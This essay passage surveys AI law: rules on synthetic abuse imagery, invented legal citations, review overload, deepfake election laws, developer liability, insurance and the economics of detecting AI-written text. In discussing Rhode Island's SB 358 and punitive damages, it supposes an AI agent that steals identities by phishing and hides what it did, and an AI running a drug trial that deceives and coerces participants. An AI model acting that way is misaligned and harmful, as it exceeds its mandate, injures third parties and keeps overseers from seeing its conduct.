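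Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One of its provisions shifts the burden of proof for computer images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor. The prosecution no longer has to prove that the child exists, but the defendant can escape conviction by proving that nobody used a real child to make the image, provided he announces this defence before trial. A producer who kept his files can probably prove this, but someone who downloaded a picture from a stranger usually can't. The Supreme Court had warned about that difficulty in 2002, without deciding whether a broader defence could save such a law.

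The 2003 Act applies to obscene images of child abuse however they were made. It covers drawings, cartoons and sculptures as well as photographs, and expressly includes images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors have to prove that the work is obscene rather than that the child is real, which means convincing a jury that it is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value.

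The Act also makes it a crime to offer or ask for material in a way intended to make someone believe it shows a real child. The prosecutor has to prove what the defendant communicated, so the offence is complete even if the pictures are synthetic or don't exist. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *United States v. Williams* in 2008. It is probably the neatest solution of the three, because an advertisement or a chat message is far easier to interpret than a picture, but it doesn't cover people who make no such offer or request.

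How an image was made still matters when the charge is simple possession. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of obscene images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The government conceded that none depicted a real child. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Anderegg* that he could not be prosecuted for having the images at home, because a 1969 ruling protects the possession of obscenity there. Possession alone would have been a crime if the children had been real. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor.

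The judges wrote that they had concerns about these lines but could not redraw them. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the scale of AI images justifies reconsidering the 2002 reasoning, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In 2003 a federal appeals court reasoned that jurors could tell real images from virtual ones by looking at them. That is a poor assumption now, which strengthens both papers' case. Prosecutors may therefore depend increasingly on matching pictures to children the police have already identified.

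### Defects that anyone can check

Courts have had much less trouble with AI-written legal briefs. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 for filing citations they hadn't checked and standing by them after their opponents and the court could not find the cases. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. By late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred decisions worldwide about invented material in court filings.

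An invented citation is easy to prove, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. Federal rules already require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into what they file, so it doesn't matter whether a chatbot, a careless trainee or a liar is to blame. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, considered making lawyers certify that they had not used generative AI or had checked its output, but dropped the idea in 2024. The certificate would have added little, since a lawyer who cites a fictitious case can be punished with or without one.

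FTC rules on deception work similarly. Since October 2024 it has been illegal for a business to create or buy reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. Investigators can look for payments to a review broker, or for a reviewer who doesn't appear in the sales records. The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, covers anyone who poses as a business or one of its officers, which would include the fake company director. In September 2026 the agency asked for comments on whether to extend its action to advertising practices that help such scams, according to Newsroom America (2026).

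These rules catch only defects that someone can check and does check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on AI and the limits of human review, cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences contained at least two references that were probably invented. The reviewers could have looked them up, but presumably had too much else to read. A legal brief with real citations but a bad argument also passes, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Supporters of neutral rules accept this because courts have never fined people merely for arguing badly.

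### Limits on quantity

Some institutions are worried about the number of submissions they receive rather than defects in them. A journal with 10,000 submissions and 50 reviewers has too many to review properly, even if every paper is honest. It can limit submissions and enforce the limit by counting them, whether or not AI was used.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, whether or not they used AI. It also refuses to treat applications that AI substantially developed as the applicant's original ideas. The agency can enforce the limit by counting applications, but it needs evidence of how an application was written to enforce the rule on originality.

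On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap and complained of thin, narrow papers. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose to a then-record 42,152 in October. The cap was enforceable, since the server can refuse a third paper automatically. It is harder to tell from one month whether the cap was effective, because submissions might have risen further without it. But a cap on each person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting, or from people who used to submit once a year and now submit every month.

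Naito offers a simple model of why such measures run out. Let V be the number of submissions, L the time needed to review each one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. Review is meaningful only while

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose the workload V × L grows at a constant annual rate g, and reviewers start with s times the capacity they need. If capacity stays fixed, they become overloaded after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years. With twice the necessary capacity and 30% growth, that takes 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers adds only 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate to 15% extends the original period to about five years. Naito concludes that institutions should slow the growth in work they admit instead of relying on hiring. Reviewers would never fall behind if their number also grew by 30% a year, but few institutions can train people that fast.

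Applicants can get around a cap on the number of submissions by making each one longer. Naito would therefore score submissions on features that software can count, so nobody has to judge the content or decide whether AI wrote it. For a patent application, these might be the number of claims, pages and references, each divided by the median for the field. The score multiplies these ratios together, treating any ratio below one as one. An application with twice the median number of claims, three times the median number of pages and fewer references than the median would score six. Patent offices already charge for some of these features. The European Patent Office, for example, charges extra for each claim after the 15th.

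Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours, and long or excess submissions would have to meet an extra requirement to enter the queue. Naito wants submitters to give a verified person's time, because a fee would favour the rich and AI can copy almost everything else for free. In his example, the person waits at an office for two hours, multiplied by how far the score exceeds the limit, so a very heavy submission might take 16 hours. He doesn't recommend this as it stands, since it would be hard on disabled people and anyone who lives far from the office, but uses it to show that a design could meet all his conditions. Any such scheme must also confirm that each submitter is one person, and Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose.

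In the model's simulations, which assumed growth rates, the full design had a modest benefit. It delayed overload until the eighth year in the median run, compared with the fifth year when institutions only hired reviewers. Limiting the number of submissions without scoring them also led to overload in the fifth year. That is discouraging for arXiv's approach, although the simulated limit let volume double before it took effect and diverted some resources from hiring. If applicants learned to beat the scores within about six years, the full design lost its advantage in most runs. Nobody has tried the scheme, so these figures show how the assumptions interact and do not forecast what any institution would experience.

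### Complaints, false requests and offenders abroad

Rules against harm usually depend on somebody noticing the harm. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaint website if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. A woman who doesn't know that a forged image of her is circulating can't send a request or a complaint. Hashes help with copies of a picture she has already reported, but someone with an image generator can make a new one in seconds, which she must also find and report. One reply is that the victim is still the best source of evidence, because consent is the fact that matters and she knows whether she gave it. That argument is much weaker for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a flood of misleading health advice, because no one person has much reason to complain.

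False requests are a more serious objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The text gives her some support. The criminal offences involving images of adults exclude matters of public concern and things that people voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal duty contains neither exception. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy picture even if publishing it was not a crime. The platform would have reason to comply, because it could be penalised for refusing but not for removing the picture in good faith. The person who posted the picture has no right of appeal under the Act.

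Platforms can reject removal requests that lack a signature or other required details, which stops the laziest abuse. Ball's proposal would have been less strict, giving platforms 10 business days to decide, placing duties only on the largest ones, and expressly exempting news, satire and political speech. But slower removal can hurt victims, because an intimate image can reach a victim's whole school in an afternoon. The European and Chinese rules suggest that the problem is mostly the lack of an appeal, not the speed of removal.

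Anonymous and foreign offenders are hard to reach under any rule that punishes people, as Curl and Rozenshtein noted. A removal duty partly avoids this problem, since a platform can take down an image without anyone identifying the poster. But the platform may also be foreign. Strahler had several accounts on Motherless, a pornography site based in the Netherlands. According to Cole, the site went offline in May 2026, when the Dutch authorities acted after a CNN investigation. The FTC has much less power over a site with no American staff, assets or customers, and is unlikely to collect a fine from it.

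### Free speech and elections

Laws against election deepfakes show where the approach conflicts with the US Constitution. In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election media, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws. A federal judge blocked most of AB 2839 that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The same month he ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In early 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's election deepfake law in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

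Ball had expected the courts to give political speech broad protection even when it involves AI. These laws covered only digitally created or altered media, so they were not fully neutral about the tools used. Extending them to all deceptive election messages would have made them harder to defend under the Constitution, because they would have restricted far more speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours and refused to treat lies as unprotected merely because they are false. A neutral rule is safest when it relies on a harm that courts already recognise, such as fraud or defamation, but misleading voters about a candidate often doesn't qualify as either.

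In January 2024 a political consultant, Steven Kramer, arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Nobody seriously disputed that the voice was AI-generated. In 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, charges that did not depend on the use of AI. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which telephone records could prove, but Kramer said he would not pay.

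## The case for liability

Kramer said he would not pay his fine, but Lingo Telecom, the company that carried his calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Companies are usually easier to find than fraudsters and have more money. Supporters of liability want to make the companies that build or deploy AI pay for the harm it does. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers in its own systems, where regulators see very little.

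### Making developers carry the risk

The most persistent advocate of liability is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he describes AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. Governments can tax carbon emissions because every tonne does about the same damage. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI company's decisions that precisely, but courts can often trace a particular injury to a particular system. Weil would therefore make the company pay damages after an injury occurs.

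Unlike safety rules, liability doesn't require officials to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible should expect to pay almost nothing. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability also gives companies a reason to keep making a product safer after release, whereas approval rules give them little reason to do so once the product is approved. He thinks this matters most for people who aren't customers, such as someone whose identity an AI agent steals, because they can't respond to harm by leaving the company.

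Weil favors strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the claimant must show what the defendant should have done differently. Weil notes that a court hearing a road accident case asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask AI developers only whether they followed established safety practices, although nobody yet knows which practices would make very capable systems safe.

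He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close one gap. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals identities through phishing emails and hides what it has done. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the conduct would be wrongful for a person, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it.

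Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, so Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

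0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive another $20 million. Weil accepts that courts would resist, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be 200 times.

The award may even be too small. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, a company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so courts would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference.

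### What a claimant has to prove

In most legal systems a claimant must prove damage, a fault or defect, and a causal link between them. The claimant must also show that the product involved was the defendant's. In most accidents this is too obvious to dispute, since a driver with faulty brakes, for example, knows who made the car.

Plaintiffs normally have to identify whose product harmed them, but the victim of an anonymous deepfake does not know whose model produced it. American courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other illnesses after their mothers took a drug in pregnancy. Nobody could tell whose pills each mother had taken, so the California Supreme Court let the women recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those manufacturers had all sold the same drug, which was equally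 dangerous whoever made it. AI models differ in their safeguards, so a court that extended the rule to deepfakes would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

Chatbot conversations rarely raise this problem. The user knows which service she opened, and the provider normally stores what both sides wrote.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software that customers use online, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or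 that the law requires. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability in their terms of service.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. AI systems may not stay under them for long, since a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile documents specially, though the court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The court then presumes that the product was defective if:

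- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Judges must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, and the defendant can rebut these presumptions.

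Missing logs can also count against the manufacturer. If a product can't record its own operation as the law requires, the court presumes a defect. The AI Act requires this logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most chatbots are not in that category, and the EU has postponed the requirement.

These provisions help claimants who can't see inside a product, but not those who don't know whose product harmed them, because a court can order disclosure only from a defendant. The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the accounts clerk's employer nor a pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster could claim.

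It is less clear whether liability covers harmful advice, because the preamble classes AI systems as products but says that information is not one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian newspaper reader who had a toxic reaction after following a health column. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer would probably cite this case. Claimants could reply that a newspaper is not written for one particular reader, as a chatbot's answer is, and that under the new preamble manufacturers are responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behaviour.

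### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, so a claim over an unattributed deepfake would have failed under this law too.

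The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

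The new product rules would already cover an AI system that physically injures someone, as they would an exploding charger. The withdrawn directive would have mattered more for losses those rules leave out, such as a job an applicant misses because a recruitment tool is biased. Regulators may punish the company under the AI Act, but the Act does not compensate the applicant.

### Lawsuits in the United States

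The leading American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let his mother's product liability claim proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

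Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco by 1 December. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on 14 October, and that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases.

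A plaintiff can prove what a chatbot wrote and still lose a defamation suit. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Nobody disputed what ChatGPT had written, but in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that the journalist had not taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

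### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make such cases easier to win. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would also require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive lawsuits, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act also has a liability clause. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

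Other proposals would limit liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish how their models work and what they are designed to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" that encourages companies to be open about their practices. The exchange gives regulators information that lawsuits might take years to extract, but it takes claims away from people who don't receive that information.

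### Court rulings in China

Chinese courts have decided more of these questions, mostly over small sums. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan after its AI service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the company had not taken reasonable care, since it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its output. The rights holder gathered evidence by typing prompts into the service and saving the results, which an inspector could also do.

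In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim over false information from a chatbot. The chatbot had given him wrong details about a university and, when he corrected it, promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the promise did not bind the company. It also treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. It found none, because the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. A European claimant with a physical injury would not have to prove fault.

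In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice artist 250,000 yuan after companies used her recordings without her consent to build and sell a synthetic voice. Her voice had passed from one known company to another, so she could trace it through their contracts.

### A harmful conversation

The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In a case like this, the family may find the conversation on her phone. The provider holds its own copy and its internal test results, and should know which version of the model replied and whether any safety filter was triggered. Medical records would show what she was prescribed and whether the drug level in her blood matched the schedule.

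Courts can make providers produce logs. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised ones. Millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute therefore lost some control over their conversations. A claimant should ask early, because a provider may lawfully delete records before anyone sues. If the user ran an open-weight model on her own computer, there may be no provider log.

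Chat logs often contain evidence for both sides of a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The company replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The logs can establish what Raine and ChatGPT wrote, but a jury still has to decide why he acted.

If the epilepsy claim succeeds, OpenAI or its insurer pays. An EU court could presume a defect or a causal link, but it might reduce the award if the patient was at fault for ignoring her doctor. A settlement is at least as likely as a judgment, and it would probably keep the most revealing documents private.

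### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose a woman gets a call in which an AI imitation of her daughter's voice begs for €8,000, and she sends the money. The bank can prove the payment, and the telephone company has a record of the call, although the number may be false. Usually nobody recorded the voice. The maker of the voice tool may have logged the audio and the customer's payment card, but the victim does not know which maker to ask. Some voice models also run on a home computer, in which case the maker may have no log.

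| | Harmful conversation | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | Saved on the user's device and the provider's servers | Usually lost when the call ends |
| Which system produced it | Known from the start | Known only to the fraudster |
| Proof of damage | Medical records | Bank records |
| Proof of a defect | Provider's tests, by court order | Out of reach until someone identifies the tool |
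| Who is likely to pay | The provider or its insurer, if the claim succeeds | The victim, unless a bank must refund her |

Investigators can sometimes identify the software behind a fake recording. The security company Pindrop analysed the fake Biden call and traced it to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account. But that call received wide news coverage, and few families have a clean copy of a scam call or a security company willing to study it.

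Even a victim who identified the tool would have trouble getting its maker to pay. The EU's product rules exclude her financial loss, and in the United States she would have to show that the maker should have prevented the crime. In Britain, by contrast, banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 since October 2024, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Nobody has to prove that the voice was synthetic. Banks can prevent some of these losses by delaying suspicious payments and closing fraudsters' accounts. But voice-cloning companies pay nothing under this rule, so it gives them no incentive to improve their safeguards.

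The two cases expose a tension in Weil's argument. He thinks liability is most needed for strangers, who have no market power over developers, but strangers usually have the weakest evidence.

### Whether insurers can police developers

If developers faced large claims, they would buy insurance, and insurers would start to decide which safeguards developers need. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do this well, given insurers' record with cyberattacks over more than two decades.

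Insurers lacked data, since companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed tactics, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security mostly by questionnaire, which could not show whether a safeguard was properly set up. They based premiums largely on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. They also didn't know which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they sent to manage incidents sometimes kept the details out of writing in case of a lawsuit.

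Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have trouble pricing most AI risks. Insurers might price the risk of driverless car crashes well, because crashes are easy to see and count. But if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers will help developers avoid paying without making them safer, and they prefer laws such as California's SB 53 that make companies report risks and incidents.

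In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil now centres his proposal on insurance, arguing that frontier developers should have to carry liability cover. He argues that insurers can cover AI without a record of losses, as they once did with satellites and nuclear reactors. They can set a cautious price and charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which rewards developers for openness. His model is American car insurance, where insurers pay for the injuries that drivers cause and so fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Supporters of licensed verifiers cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, but Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He concedes that premiums won't reflect extreme catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than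 it has, and he would keep some public oversight for those.

Both sides cite cyber insurance. Weil uses it to show that insurers will sell cover while data are still limited, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff show that selling cover does not necessarily make customers safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* offers some evidence of a safety benefit, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

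Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence about competition is more awkward for Weil. He opposes letting developers choose their own auditors because they would pick lenient ones, yet many cyber insurers kept their questionnaires for fear of losing clients to less demanding rivals. Weil answers that a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes. That is persuasive for frequent losses, but when losses are rare, an insurer could collect premiums for years before finding out it had charged too little.

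An insurer pays only the claims that someone can bring. If nobody can connect a cloned voice to the tool that made it, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand better safeguards.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but insurers may be just as wary of the companies that develop it. Under Weil's 2024 version of compulsory insurance, a developer could not deploy its system unless it found an insurer or enough capital to insure itself, so insurers would have much the same power as a licensing authority.

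## How much detection a rule needs

Insurers, courts and regulators can change what people do only if they can tell often enough who broke a rule. A short calculation shows how often is enough, and when a heavier fine can and can't make up for weak detection. This partly explains why some people want to label AI output and others would rather regulate chips, developers or harms.

### The price of breaking a rule

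Suppose freelance writers must label any text that AI wrote. A writer would gain G by leaving the label off, because clients pay more for human work. An enforcer runs a detector on her text and charges a fine F if the detector flags it. The detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f.

If she breaks the rule, she expects to pay tF. If she writes the text herself, she still expects to pay fF, because the detector sometimes flags honest work. Breaking the rule therefore costs her only (t − f)F more than obeying it, and the fine deters her only if

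F ≥ G / (t − f).

Suppose a writer gains €1,000 by breaking the rule, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If the detector catches 90% of AI texts, a fine of about €1,124 is enough to deter cheating, and an honest writer loses about €11 per text on average to false flags. If it catches only 5%, the fine has to be €25,000, and the honest writer loses €250 per text on average.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A government can then save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more severely. Becker's basic model leaves out wrongful convictions. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, describes later models that include them, by Png in 1986 and by Polinsky and Shavell. Rizzolli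 and Stanca (2012) point out that in this standard theory, acquitting a guilty person weakens deterrence exactly as much as convicting an innocent one, although most people think convicting the innocent is worse.

Becker's trade-off still works for the number of checks. Suppose the enforcer tests only one text in a hundred with the strong detector. The fine has to rise a hundredfold, to about €112,000, but the honest writer's expected loss stays at €11 because the enforcer tests her a hundred times less often. (She might reasonably object to the size of the fine if she is the unlucky one.)

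Raising the fine doesn't make up for inaccurate checks, because honest writers who are wrongly flagged pay it too. At the smallest fine that deters rule-breaking, an honest writer's expected loss is G × f / (t − f), where G is the gain from breaking the rule, t is the share of AI texts the detector flags, and f is the share of human texts it flags. If G is €1,000, f is 1% and t is only 2%, she expects to lose €1,000, as much as the rule-breaker stood to gain. If t equals f, the detector is no better than chance, and no fine deters anyone because raising it adds the same amount to the expected losses of honest writers and rule-breakers.

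Using AI can even make a writer less likely to be flagged. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 12%. If every flag had led to the same fine, using AI would have cut these writers' expected fine by about four-fifths.

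The formula also implies that if the fine has an upper limit F, t − f must be at least G / F. If a freelancer can pay no more than €5,000 and would gain €1,000 by breaking the rule, t − f must be at least 20 percentage points. A smaller gain requires a smaller difference, so weak detection may be enough for rules that people have little reason to break.

People may not respond to fines as the formula predicts. Becker noted that judges commonly believe the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence, and Curl and Rozenshtein also stress this. In Becker's framework, this means that offenders like risk. If so, a 5% chance of paying €25,000 deters them less than the formula implies.

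Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questions whether wrongful convictions weaken deterrence at all. This doubt seems strongest in cases of mistaken identity, where a court might convict someone of a stranger's crime whether or not they had committed one of their own. It applies much less to AI detection, because a detector can wrongly flag a text as AI-written only if the writer obeyed the rule.

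Fear of mistaken liability may also change how honest people behave. Schwartz describes a rival group of models in which people choose how careful to be, and this fear usually makes them too careful. A writer who fears a false flag might label work she wrote herself as AI-made, or stop publishing. Schwartz thought the theory had limited practical use because there was so little evidence of how often legal errors happen or how people respond to them.

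### A limit on every detector

Better engineering can raise t − f only up to a point. Suppose a customer-service reply can take only three forms. Human staff write the first 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. An AI system writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A detector does best by flagging the third form, which gives t = 50%, f = 20% and a gap of 30 points. If it also flags the second form, both rates rise by 30 points and the gap stays the same.

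The same argument works for any number of possible texts. A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag, and t − f is the probability that AI produces something in that set minus the probability that a person does. The gap is largest if the detector flags exactly those texts that AI is more likely to produce. Statisticians call this largest gap the total variation distance between the two sources. Writing P_A(x) for the probability that AI produces text x and P_H(x) for the probability that a person does, it is

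TV = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible text. In the example it is half of 30% + 0% + 30%. It equals 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. Schnell describes it as one minus the overlap between the sources, and no classifier, however clever, can remove the overlap.

The smallest fine that could deter anyone is therefore G / TV, even with the best possible detector. For the three replies, that is about €3,333. Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, use TV to limit another common accuracy measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. If TV is 0.1, this chance is at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

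Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the output of unmarked AI systems can come arbitrarily close to human work, whereas a watermark deliberately separates the two. In the simplified scheme with favoured tokens, a detector can catch slightly more than half of marked 200-token texts while flagging about one human text in 350. At that detection rate, a fine of about €1,900 would deter a violation that gains €1,000, however well the model writes.

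But the true positive rate varies between writers. If a writer paraphrases the text until the watermark is gone, her t falls towards f, and a fine that deters colleagues who don't paraphrase no longer deters her.

### What one flag proves

The fine in the formula doesn't depend on how many people break the rule, but the strength of a flag as evidence does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts break the rule. The detector that catches 90% flags 90 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about 91% of its flags are correct. The detector that catches 5% flags five texts that break the rule and the same nine that don't, so only 36% of its flags are correct. A civil court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not couldn't rely on a flag from the second detector alone.

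When a rule succeeds in reducing violations, its detector's flags become less reliable. If the strong detector and the fine reduce violations from one text in ten to one in a hundred, the share of correct flags falls from 91% to 48%, although the detector has not changed.

Some detectors report a percentage instead of a flag. Schnell warns against reading "98% AI-generated" as a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. The number might be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a score the detector's maker calibrated on a very different mix of texts.

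An enforcer can treat a flag as a reason to investigate drafts, a provider's logs or payment records. Then t and f describe the whole investigation, not just the detector. The total variation distance between AI and human texts no longer limits them, because the additional evidence doesn't come from the text.

### Many items from one account

Enforcers can also check several items from the same source. Suppose a website uses AI for all of its 200 articles and labels none of them. The weak detector, which catches 5% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, would flag about ten of these articles, compared with about two of 200 human-written articles from an honest publisher. An enforcer who acts only against publishers with six or more flags would catch about 94% of such rule-breakers and accuse fewer than 2% of the honest publishers, provided that the detector's errors on different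 articles are independent.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that detection is nearly always feasible with enough samples, as long as the distributions of human and AI text still differ. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance between them, so halving the distance requires about four times as many.

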